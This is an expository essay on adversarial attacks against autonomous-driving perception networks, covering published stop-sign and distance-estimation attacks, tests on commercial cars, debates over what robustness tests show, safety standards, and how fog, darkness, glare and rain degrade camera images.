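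For a network that estimates depth or distance, the error is in metres. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the network that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the car in front. They changed only the part of each video frame that showed this car and compared the new estimate with the one for the unaltered frame, so they needed no labels for the true distance. They also tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, which they had set up to find only stop signs.

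| Change to the image | Average change in estimated distance, car within 20 m | Same, car 20–40 m away | Share of stop signs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 63.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 61.0% |
| Auto-PGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 89.3% |

In the distance test, Auto-PGD made cars less than 20 metres ahead appear 34 metres further away on average, which is the dangerous direction. The effect was much smaller for distant cars. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller area a distant car covers in the image. A car at 40 metres covers about a sixteenth as many pixels as one at 10 metres, so the optimiser has far fewer pixel values to change. The average for random noise may understate its effect, because positive and negative changes cancel out.

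The detector missed more stop signs under random noise than under Auto-PGD, which is odd because an optimised change should do at least as much damage as a random one of the same size. Chen and colleagues give neither the perturbation budget nor the strength of the noise, so the noise may have been larger. Auto-PGD may also have been optimising a loss that had little to do with detecting the sign. Either way, the 89.3% is poor evidence that the detector resists adversarial perturbations.

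They also compared defences, and each had a drawback. Randomly resizing and padding each frame before the network processed it cut the Auto-PGD error at close range from 34.45 metres to 5.04, but made cars 60 to 80 metres away appear about 21 metres too close. Repairing each frame with an image-generating model reduced the error to 4.98 metres, but took one to two seconds per image, far too slow for driving.

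Retraining on a mixture of perturbations reduced the same error to 5.84 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away in noisy images, the retrained network underestimated the distance by 43 metres on average. The other three attacks produced average errors below 1.5 metres at that range, so I would give the 43-metre figure little weight unless a repeat test confirmed it.

The detector is a clearer example of retraining that made a model worse. After it was retrained only on images with sticker-like patterns, its mean average precision under the fast gradient sign method fell from 72.7% to 40.8%. This score combines missed signs and false detections.

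For a steering network, the error is in the steering angle or turn rate. Sohail and colleagues searched for round patches of noise that changed a robot's steering as much as possible while covering few pixels. When they optimised the patches on one image, the median success rate was 50.0%. It rose to 57.5% when they used several images, and to 70.0% when they also directed the search towards the parts of the image that most influenced the steering. They repeated some of the tests on the physical robot. Of the perturbations that caused a failure in simulation, 95% also did so on the robot, but a third of those that made the real robot fail had not caused a failure in simulation.

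Vision-language driving models are harder to score. They take camera images and text as input and can answer in words, for instance that the car should slow down for a pedestrian. A change in wording is not necessarily an error, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. A tester first has to extract something comparable from each answer, such as whether the model decides to brake. If the model also outputs a planned path, the path's deviation in metres is easier to measure.

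### From pixels to printed patterns

So far, the optimiser has changed an image's pixel values directly. Someone who prints a pattern and sticks it on a road sign has much less control. The camera records the sign from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, and the printer does not reproduce every colour exactly. The pattern can also cover only the sign, not the sky behind it.

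Distance alone can erase a faint pattern. Suppose a stop sign fills 64 by 64 pixels at 10 metres. At 40 metres it fills 16 by 16, so each pixel averages an area that 16 pixels covered before. If the pattern brightened half of those 16 pixels by 8 steps and darkened the other half by 8, the average is unchanged and the pattern disappears.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) observed this effect with the YOLO detector in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered photographs of stop signs, allowing large changes of up to 51 brightness steps, and photographed the printed results. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with a many-step attack, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO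 rarely misread the altered signs. In one drive it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others.

They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would be in little danger. Their evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as the one in their title. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so the perturbations could cause few additional misses, and they had computed each perturbation for a single view. They did ask whether someone could construct one that works from many views.

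Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question the same month with a method they call Expectation Over Transformation. It puts the changes of view inside the optimisation:

maximise over δ: the average, over views t, of L(θ, t(x + δ), y).

Here t is a randomly chosen way of viewing the object, with its own distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise. At each step, the optimiser samples some views, computes the slopes for each, and changes the perturbation in the direction that raises the average loss. It would keep a change that raises the loss by 0.5 in all ten views, but reject one that raises it by 5 in one view and lowers it by 1 in the other nine, because the average effect is −0.4. Athalye and colleagues used the same principle, but aimed for a particular wrong answer and penalised visible changes.

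They used this to compute a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle, so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. A printed baseball was less successful, with the intended wrong label in 59 photographs and the correct label in 10.

Athalye and colleagues report that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. By their measure of colour difference per pixel, the patterns for simulated three-dimensional objects were about a hundred times as large as those for flat images. A pattern that survives on a real object may therefore far exceed the limits that researchers set for changes to stored images, and people can often see it.

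### The argument over altered stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used visible patterns that looked like something people ignore, instead of invisible changes. One was a poster that resembled a faded stop sign, and another was a set of black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti. They optimised the patterns over both computed variations and photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles.

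In the stationary tests, a classifier for 17 types of US road sign labelled the stop sign with the black and white stickers "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. Some of these results were close. From 5 feet at an angle of 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car that approached at up to 20 miles per hour, and tested every tenth frame. The classifier gave the intended wrong label in 84.8% of these frames for the stickers and in all of them for the poster. It labelled the unaltered sign correctly every time.

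But they had cut the sign out of each frame by hand before giving it to the classifier. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are never exactly centred on the sign, so a pattern also has to work when shifted within the box.

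The objection about cropping was sound. When Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the images semi-randomly, the same classifier gave the intended wrong answer 70% of the time on average, although it gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases. But detectors could be fooled too. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled both of the detectors the same researchers had suggested in October might be immune. The patterns also worked on physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also report that an improved version of their method worked on YOLO.

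### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, rather than a research detector. The researchers had no access to the car's network, yet their printed signs consistently fooled the system in real driving. Because they fooled only one car, the result does not show how common the weakness is.

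*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. Because the cars' networks are secret, they computed each pattern on two publicly available detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), so there were five functions to test and 30 combinations of function, method and detector.

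They drove past each sign three times and checked whether the car displayed it when the driver would need it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other research networks.

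Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. If the approach consists of m stretches, and the pattern works in each with probability p, the chances are roughly

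hiding a real sign: pᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and five stretches, the pattern hides a real sign only 3% of the time, but a pattern that creates a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. The usual measure, an average over frames, would be 50% for both. This makes a large difference to published results. Even when Wang and colleagues computed the pattern of Eykholt and colleagues with full access to the target detector, it hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. With memory taken into account, it fell to 6.6%. (The formula treats the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't, so these are rough estimates.)

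But memory cannot explain all the results. The car that was fooled was one of the three with a memory, while the car without one resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The simpler explanation is that the patterns did not transfer to most of the cars' networks. This would also fit the fact that every attack on speed-limit signs failed, even on the car whose stop-sign function was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that this car's manufacturer may have tuned the two functions differently. Nobody outside the companies can check these explanations without access to the networks.

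The 28 failures are also limited evidence of safety. The tests covered only patterns that hide a sign, and by the formula above a false sign is easier to produce. An attacker with a copy of the car's own network would not have to rely on transfer. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they count every car sold by the relevant brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models. They ran all the tests at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, and recorded only whether the sign appeared on the display. The results therefore give no error rate for ordinary signs in rain or at night, and they do not show how the driver or the car would have responded to a missing sign.

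## What passing or failing an adversarial test is taken to show

An adversarial test may check only whether a particular pattern hides a particular sign, but people draw much broader conclusions from the result. Some treat a good score as evidence that a network is safe to use, and others treat a successful attack as evidence that the network will fail on the road. Each argument needs at least three premises, which researchers rarely state in full.

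### Two arguments

The argument from passing to safety goes like this:

1. Natural conditions such as fog and glare lie within the tested perturbations, or resistance to those perturbations carries over to natural conditions.
2. The worst case says something about how often the network makes errors in use.
3. Component failures are what produce system failures.

Therefore, a network that passes the test is safe in use.

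There are two ways to support Premise 1. Anyone can check the first by measuring how much fog changes an image and comparing that with the perturbation budget. The second is a claim about how networks behave, so checking it requires experiments.

No network comes close to withstanding every allowed perturbation on every image. Even the best one on RobustBench's main ranking gets more than a quarter of the images wrong, either as they are or after an attack. If a network did pass perfectly, and every natural condition were an allowed perturbation, its natural error rate would be zero and premise 2 would be unnecessary. An imperfect score doesn't show how likely the damaging changes are. TaxiNet, for example, processes ten images a second. It would make one error in about three years of continuous taxiing if it met a damaging change in one of every billion images, but one every ten seconds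 if it met one in every hundred. An adversarial test could give the same score in both cases.

The argument from failing to danger uses similar premises in the other direction:

1. The errors that an optimiser finds will also occur in use, because natural conditions or attackers will cause them.
2. They will occur often enough to matter.
3. When they occur, they will lead to system failures.

Therefore, a network that can be fooled will fail on the road.

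Inferring safety from a passed test and inferring danger from a failed one require different assumptions, so one inference can be wrong while the other is right. The first assumes that the system never fails unless a component fails. TaxiNet with a constant 1.8-metre error is a counterexample. The second assumes that component failures harm the vehicle, but a single bad estimate on the centreline does not.

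### Three reasons to test against an adversary

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, makes the best-known case for adversarial testing. It gives three reasons.

The first is security. The paper says to expect attacks wherever someone would benefit from a system misbehaving. Its examples include malware that passes as a harmless file and road signs altered to confuse a self-driving car, though it concedes in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

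The second is to measure worst-case behaviour, because random testing is very bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a million random trials is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%.

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each random trial, a tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An adversarial test uses an optimiser to search for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary tries to make the system misbehave and cannot, this is "strong evidence that the system will not misbehave due to *any* unforeseen randomness".

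The argument is good where it applies, but "any" is too strong. An adversary's failure to cause an error is evidence only about random changes the adversary could have chosen. The usual budget allows sensor noise of a few brightness steps but not a snow-covered runway. The adversary also has to be good at finding errors. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), which treats adversarial testing as a simpler proxy for the true worst case, makes this point about any fixed attack.

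The third reason is to measure progress towards human-level abilities. Networks match people on many image tasks, yet perturbations can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they note that people in a hurry also seem vulnerable to some perturbations. This reason holds even if the errors never occur outside a laboratory, so it gives little support to claims about road safety. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey, still repeats all three reasons when discussing vehicles.

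Carlini and colleagues do not accept that passing the test shows a network is safe. They say that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to more realistic attacks. But they think a network that small pixel changes can fool will almost certainly be vulnerable to realistic attacks too.

If a network fails an adversarial test, it follows logically that a real attacker who can do everything the tested one can is able to cause the same errors. Someone who uploads an image file can change any pixel, so they can cause every error that PGD finds. Someone with a printer and a road sign has far less control, and most of the patterns tested on commercial cars had no effect. Pixel changes caused by weather are not chosen to fool the network. For signs and weather, then, experiments are needed to show that failing the test predicts real-world failure.

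### What would a real attacker do?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for but did not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small for a person to notice. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that detects copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will put up with the visible changes.

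They are equally sceptical about the altered stop sign. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Either method needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind and are missing from some junctions that should have them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network on RobustBench misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered images, so this would take about 19 attempts on average. The resistant network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% and would take about 8 attempts, so the defence makes the network less secure against this attack.

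They then attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel of a handwritten digit. They made it fail every time by changing only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, although a person could still read the digits. Even drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle worked, after a median of six tries and without access to the network's parameters. Resistance to one kind of change therefore does not necessarily carry over to another.

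One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this and wrote a separate subsection to explain why. For security, Goodfellow argued, it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks, and errors from the fast gradient sign method are highly predictable. A designer should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. If a share p of the images carries an adversarial perturbation,

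overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary images + p × accuracy under attack.

Based on RobustBench's scores under attack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues is more accurate overall than the undefended one only if more than about 14.5% of images are attacked. For the best network on the leaderboard, the break-even point is about 1.5%. These networks classify small photographs, so the exact values don't apply to a car, but the trade-off does. If a car never meets an attacker, the undefended network is the better choice, unless adversarial training also helps with fog or glare.

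Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a more practical objection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They cite abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and say that security practitioners have therefore not made adversarial defences a priority. They want researchers to define threats precisely and account for the attacker's costs. Their case-study material includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for software that detects network intrusions, where an outsider has no access to the model's gradients.

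One reply is that an attacker can find the same sort of error without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could use fuzzing, which here amounts to random search. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, a long-standing principle in cryptography. Testers who follow this principle assume a well-informed attacker, even if they have no record of one.

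Evidence from phishing is also of limited use for cars. Phishers make money and can try again every day at almost no cost, so there are many real attacks to study. Nobody has a comparable collection of attacks on car cameras. The lack of known cases could mean attackers have no motive, or few cars have been worth attacking so far.

The dispute about attackers hardly matters to a manufacturer using adversarial search to find defects in its own network. Gilmer and colleagues accept this use. In their view, a mistake that an optimiser uncovers is a mistake like any other, and engineers should fix it if they can. Whether a particular error is worth removing depends on how often it would occur and how the repair affects accuracy on ordinary images.

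### A well-posed problem, but for which purpose?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that problems in adversarial attack research have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models, because a "harmful" answer has no formal definition and an attacker can write any prompt. They contrast this with image perturbations, which have a clear goal, a simple limit such as 8/255 and an obvious measure of success, though even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after more than a decade.

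Being well posed does not make the image problem the right one for every purpose. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small perturbations as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. It is necessary against an attacker who can edit pixels, but a car that faces only bad weather could be safe without it if the damaging perturbations never arise naturally.

They recognise at least two valid reasons for adversarial research, studying real security weaknesses and advancing scientific understanding, and ask researchers to say which one a paper serves. Estimating how often a camera network will fail in fog does not directly serve either purpose.

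### Attacks and weather in law and standards

The car industry covers attacks and weather in different standards. Suppose a car's network places a lorry 20 metres further away than it is. The same error could fall under any of three standards, depending on its cause. ISO 26262 applies if the camera's electronics are faulty. ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attacks on vehicle security, applies if someone has stuck a computed pattern on the lorry. ISO 21448 applies if low sun caused the error and everything is working as designed.

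ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The causes it lists include a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs or diverse environmental conditions, and it describes these causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard applies to driving automation from level 1 (driver assistance) to level 5 (full automation), but it excludes cybersecurity threats. The 2022 edition is still current. ISO is preparing a second edition and began a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's published scope also excludes cybersecurity threats.

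The EU's AI Act addresses both concerns in separate paragraphs of one article. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its environment, and suggests backup systems as one way to do this. Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised people who exploit a system's weaknesses, and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Neither paragraph sets a perturbation budget or a pass mark.

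Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and want their analysis to inform the technical standards that will add detail to them. They also distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which they associate with distribution shift.

Article 15's requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Garrigues, reports that the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They will affect cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the Act as published in 2024 leaves those products mainly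 to separate vehicle and aviation laws.

A manufacturer that runs PGD on its own stored images is not modelling an attacker or the weather, so it is not obvious where the results belong. They bear on ISO 21448 most directly when the perturbation budget represents something physical, such as sensor noise. For other hazards, engineers following the standard look for "triggering conditions", the specific features of a driving scenario that set off the hazardous behaviour. A list of 216,000 brightness changes is not a triggering condition. To use it under this standard, the engineers would have to find a real scene, with its own light and weather, in which the network makes a similar error.

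## How fog, darkness, glare and rain change an image

Fog is the easiest natural condition to compare with a perturbation budget, because a short equation describes what it does to a pixel.

### The fog equation

The droplets in fog scatter light. Some of the light travelling from a surface towards the camera never arrives, and some daylight from elsewhere bounces off the droplets into the lens. This extra light is the airlight, and it gives fog its white or grey colour. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard model of daytime fog:

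observed brightness = true brightness × t + airlight × (1 − t)

t = exp(−β × distance)

Here t is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera, and a larger β means thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996/β. A visibility of 150 metres therefore gives a β of about 0.02 per metre.

Take a dark surface with a brightness of 0.2, seen from 50 metres away under an airlight of 0.8. Then t = exp(−1) = 0.37, and the camera records 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.58. The pixel has changed by 0.38, or twelve times a perturbation budget of 8/255. The change depends strongly on distance:

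| Distance to the surface | t | Recorded brightness | Change, as a multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.72 | 17 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 18 |

Thinner fog also changes an image by more than the usual budget allows, except at surfaces that are very close or already about as bright as the airlight. By definition, fog cuts visibility to less than a kilometre, so β is at least 0.003. Even at that minimum, the same dark surface changes by more than 8/255 at any distance beyond 18 metres. An adversarial test can therefore be evidence of safety in fog only if resistance to changes within the budget carries over to these much larger ones.

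The model is limited because it assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the airlight is the same across the picture. Sakaridis and colleagues note that the airlight is generally uniform only by day, since lighting at night varies from place to place.

### Darkness, glare and raindrops

In darkness, too little light reaches the camera for it to distinguish surfaces of similar brightness. Light arrives as photons, and the number that land on a pixel during one exposure varies randomly, typically by the square root of the average. Suppose two surfaces send an average of 10,000 and 9,500 photons to their pixels by day. The random variation is about 100, so the difference of 500 is obvious. With a hundredth of the light, the averages are 100 and 95 and the random variation is about 10, which hides the difference of 5.

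In low light, the camera can amplify the signal, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor. It can also keep the shutter open longer, but a car at 30 miles per hour moves 45 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs the picture. Darkening a daytime photograph lowers the pixel values but doesn't add the noise, blur or headlights found in real night images.

Glare occurs when too much light reaches the camera. It can come from the sun, oncoming headlights and reflections from snow or ice, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A pixel cannot record more than full brightness, or 1.0. If a white road line has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt 0.2, stray light that adds 0.5 to both makes the camera record 1.0 and 0.7, so the contrast falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If the stray light adds 0.8, both pixels reach 1.0 and the line disappears.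 *Robust Glare Detection* (2021) points out that the appearance of glare depends on shutter speed and exposure, so the same low sun can wash out one camera's image but not another's.

A raindrop on the lens or windscreen bends the light passing through it. *M2GAN* (2021) reports that objects seen through an out-of-focus drop look larger, rounder and badly blurred, while falling rain leaves streaks. Like an adversarial patch, a drop damages only part of the image, but nobody has chosen the pattern inside it. The drop's effect depends heavily on where it lands. A drop over the sky may do nothing, but the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) warns that a single drop can easily incapacitate a camera of any resolution.

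### Size, depth and persistence

Weather changes an image far more than a typical adversarial perturbation does, but it does not necessarily do more harm. Suppose the linear predictor described earlier has equal numbers of positive and negative weights, and everything in the picture is equally far away. The airlight then adds the same amount to every input, so its effects cancel exactly and only the loss of contrast remains. The effects of an adversarial perturbation, however, all add up.

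Once β and the airlight are fixed in the fog equation, the distance to each surface and its true brightness determine every pixel. A tester therefore needs to know how far away everything in a stored photograph is to add realistic fog to it. Fog always moves a pixel towards the airlight, whereas PGD can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour on the same wall. An optimiser could choose β and the airlight, which would make the fog an adversarial perturbation with only a few adjustable numbers.

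Weather also affects many images in a row. At ten images a second, ten minutes of fog affects 6,000. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could correct an occasional misread frame by going with the majority of frames, which is reasonable if the errors are independent. A detector that misses a sign in 30% of frames would then miss it in five consecutive frames only 0.24% of the time. But if fog causes the misses, all five frames contain the same fog, and the chance could be close to 30%.

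A detector attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, and the vehicle ignores reports that score below a threshold set by engineers. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested the detector YOLOv8x with a threshold that limited its misses to 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

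Averages over mixed weather can hide this problem. On a separate collection of real images in fog, rain, snow and sand, Taylor and colleagues found that a single threshold for all weather conditions missed 25% of the objects in fog. A car has that higher miss rate the whole time it is in fog.

### When the answer is no longer in the image

Fog can remove the information needed to recognise an object, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves the object recognisable to a person. In clear air, a pedestrian's coat of brightness 0.20 differs from a wall of brightness 0.25 just behind it by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Fog multiplies this difference by t. When visibility is 150 metres, the difference falls below one step once the pedestrian is 127 metres from the camera, and the camera may record the same number for coat and wall. When visibility is 50 metres, this happens at 42 metres.

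Processing cannot recover a difference that the camera did not record. Software can try to remove the fog by solving the equation for the true brightness, but this means dividing by t. At the limit of visibility, where t is 0.05, the division makes every error in the recorded brightness twenty times larger. This may partly explain why detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than those given defogged images in *FogDrive* (2026), a set of experiments in simulated fog. Adding radar, which fog barely affects, improved detection at every fog density.

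When an image no longer contains enough information to identify a pixel, the correct output for that pixel is "cannot see". Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built a dataset, *ACDC*, that can test for this. They collected 4,006 images in fog, rain, snow and darkness while driving in Switzerland, then drove the same routes in clear daytime weather. Annotators first labelled each adverse image on its own, leaving blank any pixel they couldn't identify with certainty. They then used the clear image of the same place and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. Pixels whose label changed between the two stages count as "invalid", meaning that a person could not reliably identify them from the adverse image alone.

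A segmentation network then has to output a category and a confidence for every pixel. The score rewards low confidence on invalid pixels and penalises it on the others. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network trained on these images, scored 70.0% when the researchers set its confidence to 100% everywhere. Using the network's own confidence values lowered the score to 67.8%, whereas perfect knowledge of which pixels were invalid would have raised it to 73.3%.

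Most weather errors, though, occur because the network has not learned to use the information in the image, rather than because that information is missing. HRNet, another segmentation network, scored 80.4% on clear images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. The version trained on those images scored only 35.3% on ACDC, but HRNet reached 75.0% after training on ACDC's own images. Training therefore recovered about 40 of the 45 lost points, so most of the information must still have been in the images. Some of the 45 points reflect a different camera and country rather than weather. On night images, training on ACDC raised the score from 20.6% to 65.3%, still about 15 points below the Cityscapes score, and a real loss of information could explain this larger gap.

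*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that cameras face physical limits and that safe operation needs other sensors as well. Retraining YOLOv8 for 25 real driving scenarios brought large gains in highway fog and direct sunlight, but average precision across all the scenarios was still only 50.23%. The conclusion may be right, but the score alone doesn't establish it, because another network had produced the training labels and mistakes in those labels would also lower the score.

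An autonomous vehicle can also check its camera before relying on the image. *Raindrops on Windshield* (Soboleva and Shipitko, 2021) proposes a fast method for finding raindrops as one such self-check, and provides 8,190 images, 3,390 of them with raindrops.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

Collecting matched images in bad weather is slow, and labelling each ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average. Most tests therefore use synthetic corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet test photographs.

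ImageNet-C draws its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures. The texture does not depend on distance, so it can hide a nearby car as thoroughly as a far-off building. The severities are also parameter settings applied uniformly to all images, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains, so "fog at severity 3" does not correspond to any visibility in metres. The image's label becomes doubtful at severity 5, the highest level, which *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out because it often obscures the object that the network is supposed to recognise.

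Foggy Cityscapes follows the physics of fog more closely. Sakaridis and colleagues made it by applying the fog equation to the Cityscapes photographs. A stereo camera took these photographs, so the small shifts between its left and right images give an estimate of distance, but the estimate is noisy and has many gaps. To repair it, the researchers divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches, fitted a flat surface to each patch with enough reliable distances, and copied those surfaces to nearby patches of similar colour. They then calculated t for every pixel and added the fog.

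*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) reports that errors in the distances still cause visible flaws in the fog. It avoids these errors by using computer-generated streets, where every distance is known exactly, but this makes the streets artificial as well as the fog. In *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations* (2019), Ozdag, Raj and colleagues also used Cityscapes stereo images to imitate natural fog, and found that the fog reduced the accuracy of Inception, a common image classifier. They remarked that researchers had studied adversarial attacks extensively but natural weather much less.

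*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests how well synthetic weather predicts performance in real weather by comparing segmentation scores under synthetic corruptions with scores on ACDC. The correlation is 0.759 when the synthetic score is averaged over all corruption types, 0.867 for snow alone, and only 0.349 for fog alone. Squared, these correlations mean that the synthetic score accounts for about 75% of the variation in real scores for snow and 12% for fog. Changes in brightness are also a poor model of real night.

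The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. That is fair for the overall average, but an engineer choosing a network for a foggy coast would learn little from each network's synthetic fog score. A high correlation also only helps to rank networks, not to estimate how many more pedestrians a network will miss in bad weather.

### Five detectors at a stop sign

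*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests weather and altered signs together. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors process its camera images.

The researchers based their pass mark on when the car would have to brake:

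stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48.3 km/h, with a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car covers 13.4 metres before braking and 12.4 metres while braking, about 25.8 metres in total. The study uses 25.55 metres. The detectors pass if their mean confidence that there is a stop sign reaches 0.75 before the car is that close to the sign, and doesn't fall below 0.75 afterwards.

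The pass mark is strict enough that if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 to make up for it, so a failure doesn't mean that every detector missed the sign. It is more lenient in rain, because the researchers used the dry-road distance for rainy scenes too. Their formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, so some rainy approaches that passed might have left too little room to stop.

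The first round covered 972 scenarios. These combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to a badly obscured one. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun did most harm. A second round of 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather and more obstacles, as well as signs with graffiti or patches taken from earlier research. The researchers describe several individual approaches in detail:

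| Stop sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, partly behind an ambulance | Clear | about 0 |
| Ordinary, partly behind a tree | Heaviest rain, full cloud, 57% fog, low sun | 0.70 |
| Altered | Clear, high sun | 0.40 |
| Altered | "Severe sun glare" | 0.40 |
| Altered | 71% fog, low sun | 0.02 |

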